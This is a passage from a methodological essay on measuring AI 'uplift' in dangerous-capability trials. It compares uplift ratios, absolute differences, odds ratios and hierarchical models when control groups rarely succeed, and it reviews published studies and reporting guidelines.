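| Claude Opus 4, ± as standard deviation | 5.8 | 0.2% | 1 in 10 million |
| Zhang and colleagues, virology test | 1.8 | 19% | 4%, all infinite |
| Zhang and colleagues, first coding task | 1.1 | 33% | 33%, all infinite |
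| Active Site's trial, core workflow | 2.3 | 15% | 0.6%, nearly all infinite |

Under its two plausible readings, the Claude 4 trial has ordinary small-sample noise, which is enough to make a cut-off of 2.8 unreliable but was always unlikely to produce an extremely large ratio. The first row would be a true heavy-tail case, although even there the normal model exaggerates the chance of extreme ratios. A ratio of 25 would require nine graded plans to average 2.5%, which is less likely with nine scores that can't be negative than with a normal variable.

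The Active Site workflow has a weak baseline and a wide interval, but the tail of its ratio is a minor part of the problem. More participants or an easier outcome would have helped far more than any correction for extreme ratios.

The individual task sets in Zhang and colleagues' study are the clearest examples of a baseline too close to zero to divide by safely. Their extreme results would all come from a control group with no correct answers, so the ratio would be missing or infinite, never a finite value like 300×. This happened once in the study, on the coding task where both groups scored zero. Searching published ratios for suspiciously large values will miss such cases because they have no ratio to report.

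## Measures and trial designs that avoid a near-zero denominator

When nobody in a control group succeeds, the study has no finite uplift ratio, but researchers can still compare the two groups' scores in other ways. These alternatives estimate different things, and some are almost as sensitive as the ratio to whether one more control participant happens to succeed.

### One data set, several measures

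Suppose 8 of 20 people complete a task with an AI system and 1 of 20 completes it without one. The baseline precision z is about 1. The table gives each measure for this result and for the results with 0 or 2 successes in the control group.

| Measure | 0 of 20 controls succeed | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 95% interval for 1 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute uplift | +40 points | +35 points | +30 points | +9 to +57 points |
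| Uplift ratio | infinite | 8 | 4 | 1.1 to 58 |
| Log ratio | infinite | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.1 to 4.1 |
| Odds ratio, this task alone | infinite | 12.7 | 6 | 1.4 to 114 |
| Odds ratio, hierarchical model | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 2.0 to 12 |
| Median ratio | 12 | 5.1 | 3.2 | 1.4 to 36 |
| Both raw scores | 40% and 0% | 40% and 5% | 40% and 10% | 22–61% and 1–24% |

Absolute uplift falls by 5 points with each additional control success, whatever the baseline, and approaches the treatment score as the baseline nears zero. Its interval is wide, but more than four fifths of the variance comes from the treatment group.

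The log ratio expresses the same multiplier as the ratio on a scale where doubling and halving are equally far from no effect. It is better than the raw ratio for averaging across tasks because it compresses extreme values, but it is still infinite when the control group has no successes.

Swapping success and failure only inverts the odds ratio, but it changes the size of the uplift ratio. In this example the success rate is 8 times as high with AI, while the failure rate falls only from 95% to 60%, a factor of 1.6. The odds ratio is 12.7 for success and 1/12.7 for failure. However, readers mistake the odds ratio for a multiplier on the success rate, which here would turn 8× into 12.7×. The headline of Zhang and colleagues makes this mistake easy.

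A hierarchical model estimates the effects on several tasks together and pulls each estimate towards their average. The row in the table assumes that other tasks have odds ratios centred on 4, with 95% of them between about 1.5 and 11. For the column with no control successes, the calculation adds half a success and half a failure to each group. The estimate barely changes with the control count because most of the information comes from the other tasks, so it will be wrong if this task is unlike them.

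Pooling can have a large effect. For the core workflow in Active Site's laboratory trial, the hierarchical model in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* moved the ratio from 0.79 to 1.32 and narrowed its interval to 0.69–2.35.

The median ratio in the table is the posterior median under flat priors, so it depends heavily on the prior when the control group has no successes. Across a set of tasks, the median ratio stays finite as long as fewer than half of the ratios are infinite.

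Readers can use the raw scores and their errors to calculate every other row except the hierarchical one, though they don't summarise the effect. They also show why the ratio is so uncertain, since true baselines of 1% and 24% both fit the data.

### Ratio or difference

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose the uplift ratio as the primary metric for harmful uses of AI because it is easy to understand and, in their view, comparable across studies. A stronger argument for ratios is that they show the relative increase in risk if harm is proportional to the chance of success. In that case, a rise from 1% to 5% multiplies the risk by five, while a rise from 50% to 54% increases it by only 8%, although both are rises of 4 percentage points.

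Defenders of the difference can reply with the same formula. Among 10,000 attempts, a rise from 1% to 5% adds 400 successes, and so does a rise from 50% to 54%. If each success does the same damage, the added harm is identical. And a large multiple of almost nothing can still be almost nothing: a tenfold rise from one in a million to one in 100,000 would add about one success per century if people made 1,000 attempts a year. (If a single success could kill millions of people, even that might matter.)

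Both sides are right about the arithmetic, but they make different assumptions about what the decision-maker already knows. A decision-maker with a good estimate of current yearly harm can multiply it by the ratio, while one who knows the number of attempts and the damage per success can multiply those by the difference.

The choice of measure also matters when the people of concern have a different baseline from the people in the trial. For example, a trial result of 8 successes with AI against 1 without might be applied to people whose chance of success without AI is 0.1%.

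| What stays the same outside the trial | Predicted success rate with AI |
|---|---|
| Absolute uplift of 35 points | 35.1% |
| Uplift ratio of 8 | 0.8% |
| Odds ratio of 12.7 | 1.3% |

The first prediction is hard to believe, so a ratio or an odds ratio is better for extrapolating to a much harder task. The ratio fails for an easier task with a 20% baseline, because eight times 20% is 160%, whereas the odds ratio gives 76%. A trial with a 5% baseline can't show which assumption holds at 0.1%. Even if the ratio were constant, the interval around the predicted 0.8% would run from 0.1% to 5.8%.

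Ratios are comparable across studies only if the scales have a true zero. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 experts and 50 students that scored answers from 1 to 10. It reports that access to GPT-4 raised mean accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, neither statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues list the result as a ratio of 1.15, but this ratio depends on the scale starting at 1. For example, scores of 2 and 3 have a ratio of 1.5, but if the scale ran from 0 to 9, the same answers would score 1 and 2, a ratio of 2. The difference would be one point on either scale. Differences are still hard to interpret because, as OpenAI acknowledged, nobody had established how many points would be a meaningful increase in risk.

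Vaccaro and colleagues also interpret the infinite ratio that results when some people can do a task with AI and none can without it. They treat it as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the highest level of scrutiny. This makes sense if the true baseline is zero, but a control group can have no successes even when the true rate is higher. With a true success rate of 5%, 36% of control groups of 20 have no successes. One success among 20 people with AI and none among 20 without it would be enough to raise the flag. To show with 95% confidence that the baseline is below 1%, a trial needs about 300 control participants, none of whom succeed.

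The ratio suits decisions that scale an existing risk estimate, provided the baseline is well above zero compared with its error. When it isn't, absolute uplift is the safer primary result. Absolute uplift also suits decisions about how many more people would succeed. The treatment score, without comparison to the baseline, shows whether people with the AI system can do the task reliably. For a wide range of tasks with different baselines, the hierarchical odds ratio is usually the best summary.

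### Amazon's rule and its results

In the Amazon study of July 2026, Gupta and colleagues based their decision on differences. They tested a model in four domains before its release, with participants who had some technical education but weren't experts. The paper gives the total as 527, described as "red teams" in one place and participants in another, but the group sizes in its results add up to 531.

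Under their rule, uplift is material if the difference on at least one metric is at least 10% of the metric's range and statistically significant at the 5% level after a correction for testing many metrics. Both conditions must hold for plans people wrote from scratch with the model and for plans they revised with it.

The researchers added a separate reliability criterion. Experts estimated the chance that each AI-assisted plan would succeed, and the researchers compared the average estimates with success rates from databases of past attempts. The last two columns below show this comparison for the plan's final goal, using the lower of the technical and operational experts' averages.

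| Domain | Crossover, control-only and AI-only groups | Material uplift | Guidance rated expert-level | Estimated chance of success with AI | Historical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 45, 47, 45 | No | 69% | 11% | 3% |
| Biological | 45, 45, 49 | No | 19% | 2.6% | 4% |
| Radiological | 43, 42, 35 | Yes | 68% | 21% | 2% |
| Nuclear | 45, 44, 46 | No | 26% | 8% | 17% |

Only the radiological domain showed material uplift, and only it fully met the reliability criterion. The chemical plans fell short on a second threshold, for an intermediate stage. Amazon then added training data aimed at the problem and updated its content moderation. Amazon reports that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds on retesting.

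A rule based on the metric's range can't produce an absurd result when the baseline is near zero, but it can overlook a large multiple. Technical experts gave the AI-assisted biological plans an average 2.6% chance of achieving their final goal, so a rise of 10 points was impossible whatever the control plans scored. If the control average had been 0.5%, the model would have multiplied the estimated chance by about five and still fallen far short of the 10-point threshold.

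This gap affects some metrics more than others. The rule requires only one metric to pass, and several could pass more easily, including the operational experts' estimates of about 20% for the same biological plans. It is also doubtful that experts can tell a 0.5% chance from a 2.6% chance, so a ratio of the two would mean little. A better remedy is to set a smaller minimum difference, before the trial, for metrics whose whole plausible range lies near zero.

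The reliability criterion partly fills the gap because it compares the treatment score with a fixed number, but that number comes from few events. The 7% threshold for the intermediate stage in the radiological domain comes from 3 cases out of 42, with a 95% interval of about 2.5% to 19%. The model's 23% is above the whole interval, so the finding still holds. The criterion also doesn't measure uplift, since plans written without AI might have exceeded the same threshold.

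The correction for multiple metrics makes the rule stricter in small trials. The result of 8 successes against 1 has a p-value of about 0.02, which would pass if it were the only metric but not if it were one of three. For safety work, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend lenient corrections, because they consider missing a dangerous effect worse than a false alarm. They also recommend publishing both the corrected and the raw p-values.

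### How many control participants a ratio needs

With a true baseline success rate p and independent participants, reaching a chosen z takes a control group of

n = z²(1 − p)/p.

| True baseline | Control participants for z = 3 | Control participants for z = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 891 | 2,475 |
| 5% | 171 | 475 |
| 10% | 81 | 225 |
| 25% | 27 | 75 |
| 50% | 9 | 25 |

Let z be the control success rate p divided by its standard error. When p is small, z = 3 requires about 9 expected control successes and z = 5 requires about 25. At z = 3, the 95% Fieller confidence set for the ratio is unbounded in 15% of repeats, so a study that depends on the ratio should aim closer to z = 5.

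Planning a study to detect a particular ratio doesn't guarantee that the baseline will be many standard errors above zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest planning for the smallest effect of concern, such as a ratio of 5, with 95% power, meaning a 95% chance of a significant result if the effect is real. By the standard formula for comparing two success rates, that takes about 470 people per group for a rise from 1% to 5%, but only about 80 for a rise from 5% to 25%. With 80 control participants and a 5% baseline, the baseline is only about two standard errors above zero (z is about 2). The study would very probably show that the AI system helps, but it could not reliably estimate the ratio.

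Trials usually split participants equally, but the best split depends on the measure. Suppose a trial has 200 people, with expected success rates of 5% in the control group and 40% in the AI group. The log ratio is most precise with about 156 people in the control group and 44 in the AI group. Compared with an equal split, this raises z from 2.3 to 2.9 and narrows the interval for the ratio from a factor of 2.4 on either side of the estimate to a factor of 2.2. But it also raises the standard error of the absolute uplift from 5.4 to 7.6 points. The absolute uplift is most precise with about 62 people in the control group and 138 in the AI group. Researchers therefore have to choose the measure before they assign anyone to a group.

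### Easier tasks and partial credit

Raising the baseline from 5% to 25% cuts the control group needed for z = 5 from 475 people to 75, a far larger reduction than any change in group sizes can offer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory with five people per group, instead recommends a task that "very few to zero individuals in the control group" can complete, because a task that most people can do without AI leaves little room to show an improvement. That is good advice for measuring a difference, but it makes the denominator of a ratio zero or close to it.

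The same paper also recommends dividing the task into segments and letting everyone attempt each segment, even after failing an earlier one. This can give a ratio a strong baseline without making the whole task easier. Suppose a task has five steps and control participants have a 55% chance of completing each one. If the steps are independent, about 5% complete all five. With AI, an 83% chance per step gives about 40%. The ratio for the whole task is still 8, but the ratio for each step is only 1.5. With 20 control participants, the baseline for each step has a z of 4.9.

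Multiplying the five step ratios gives the same ratio of 8 with half the standard error on the logarithmic scale. The 95% interval is about 3 to 22, compared with 1.1 to 58 when researchers count only complete successes. This gain in precision depends on the steps being independent. If the same few people succeed at every step, multiplying the step rates gives the wrong completion rate, and the errors in the five ratios no longer tend to cancel.

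An average of partial credit without this multiplication measures how much AI helps with the parts of a task, many of which people could already do, rather than whether it enables them to finish the task. It also changes what a given ratio means, because a score with a baseline of 55% can't rise by a factor of more than 1.8. A threshold such as fivefold uplift would be impossible to reach, and researchers would have to set a new one. Giving the control group more help has a similar effect, as when Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key paper for one task.

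Cut-offs make a near-zero denominator more likely because they turn a graded score into a rarer success. OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10, which bears more directly on who might be dangerous. Reporting the average score alongside that count retains the information from the graded scores.

### Controls from earlier trials

A company that repeats the same test for each new model can add control participants from earlier trials. With 20 current controls and 180 earlier ones, a 5% baseline is 3.2 standard errors above zero, compared with 1.0 for the current group alone. This assumes that the true baseline has not changed. If it varies between trials with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best weighted combination of old and new controls is only 1.8 standard errors above zero, and adding more people from a single earlier trial would not raise that much further.

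Baselines change. McCaslin and colleagues note that search engines increasingly include AI and websites increasingly carry AI-written text, so a control group with internet access today has different resources from one in 2023. Anthropic's control scores rose when participants had more time. Earlier controls are most useful when the task, time limit, recruitment and grading are the same, but even then a trial needs enough current controls to detect a shift in the baseline. Without them, a ratio would mix the effect of the AI system with everything else that had changed since the earlier trial.

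### Fixing the measure in advance

The Los Alamos pilot shows how much the choice of outcome can matter. Participants had two attempts at a three-day task, and a laboratory test then checked the product.

| Outcome | Control | With AI | Uplift ratio | Absolute uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 | +40 points |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1.3 | +20 points |
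| Test confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.5 | +20 points |

All three outcomes are reasonable, and all come from the same ten people. The researchers reported all three and called the study underpowered, but a researcher who picked one afterwards could report a threefold uplift or a slight one. The outcome with the lowest baseline has the highest ratio, as will often happen when someone searches many outcomes for the largest ratio.

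Researchers should therefore write down before the trial which outcome and measure they will use, and what they will report if the control group has no successes or too few for a reliable ratio. For example, they could make absolute uplift the primary result and report any ratio only as an interval. If they drop the ratio whenever the control group does badly, the published ratios will be a biased sample because they exclude those trials.

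### What current guidance asks for

The STREAM standard (McCaslin et al.) has 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests in chemistry and biology. For full credit, a developer must give the uncertainty of both the model's score and the human baseline. The standard also warns that poorly motivated or badly equipped participants can make the baseline artificially low, which would overstate the risk. It doesn't fully cover human uplift studies, for which it refers developers to guidelines from medicine and the social sciences. None of the criteria defines when a baseline is too low to use as a denominator.

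Developers don't always report both a human baseline and confidence intervals. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports on versions of the same virology test. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave confidence intervals but no human baseline, while the reports on Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3 gave the baseline but no confidence intervals.

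The 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* are the closest thing to a standard for uplift trials. Under them, researchers should name one primary outcome in advance and use a pilot to check whether scores bunch at the bottom of the scale. They should also report effect sizes in the original units with 95% confidence intervals, along with the mean, standard deviation and number of people in each group. Readers of a trial that followed all of this could calculate z and any of the simple measures. But the guidelines don't mention ratios with weak baselines, and they list the odds ratio as an acceptable standardised effect size without warning about small counts.

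Their advice on sample size would help indirectly. They recommend using a significance level of 0.005 and planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. With 80% power, that requires about 170 to 300 people per group, which gives a 5% baseline a z of 3 to 4. For a 1% baseline, even 300 people per group give a z of only 1.7.

General guidance on evaluation is less specific. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) says that baselines should be "statistically robust" but excludes human uplift studies from its scope. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, recommends always reporting the absolute and relative differences together, with a confidence interval on the difference. A paper that followed this advice would report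 the 35-point difference alongside the "8×", but could still give the 8× without a confidence interval.
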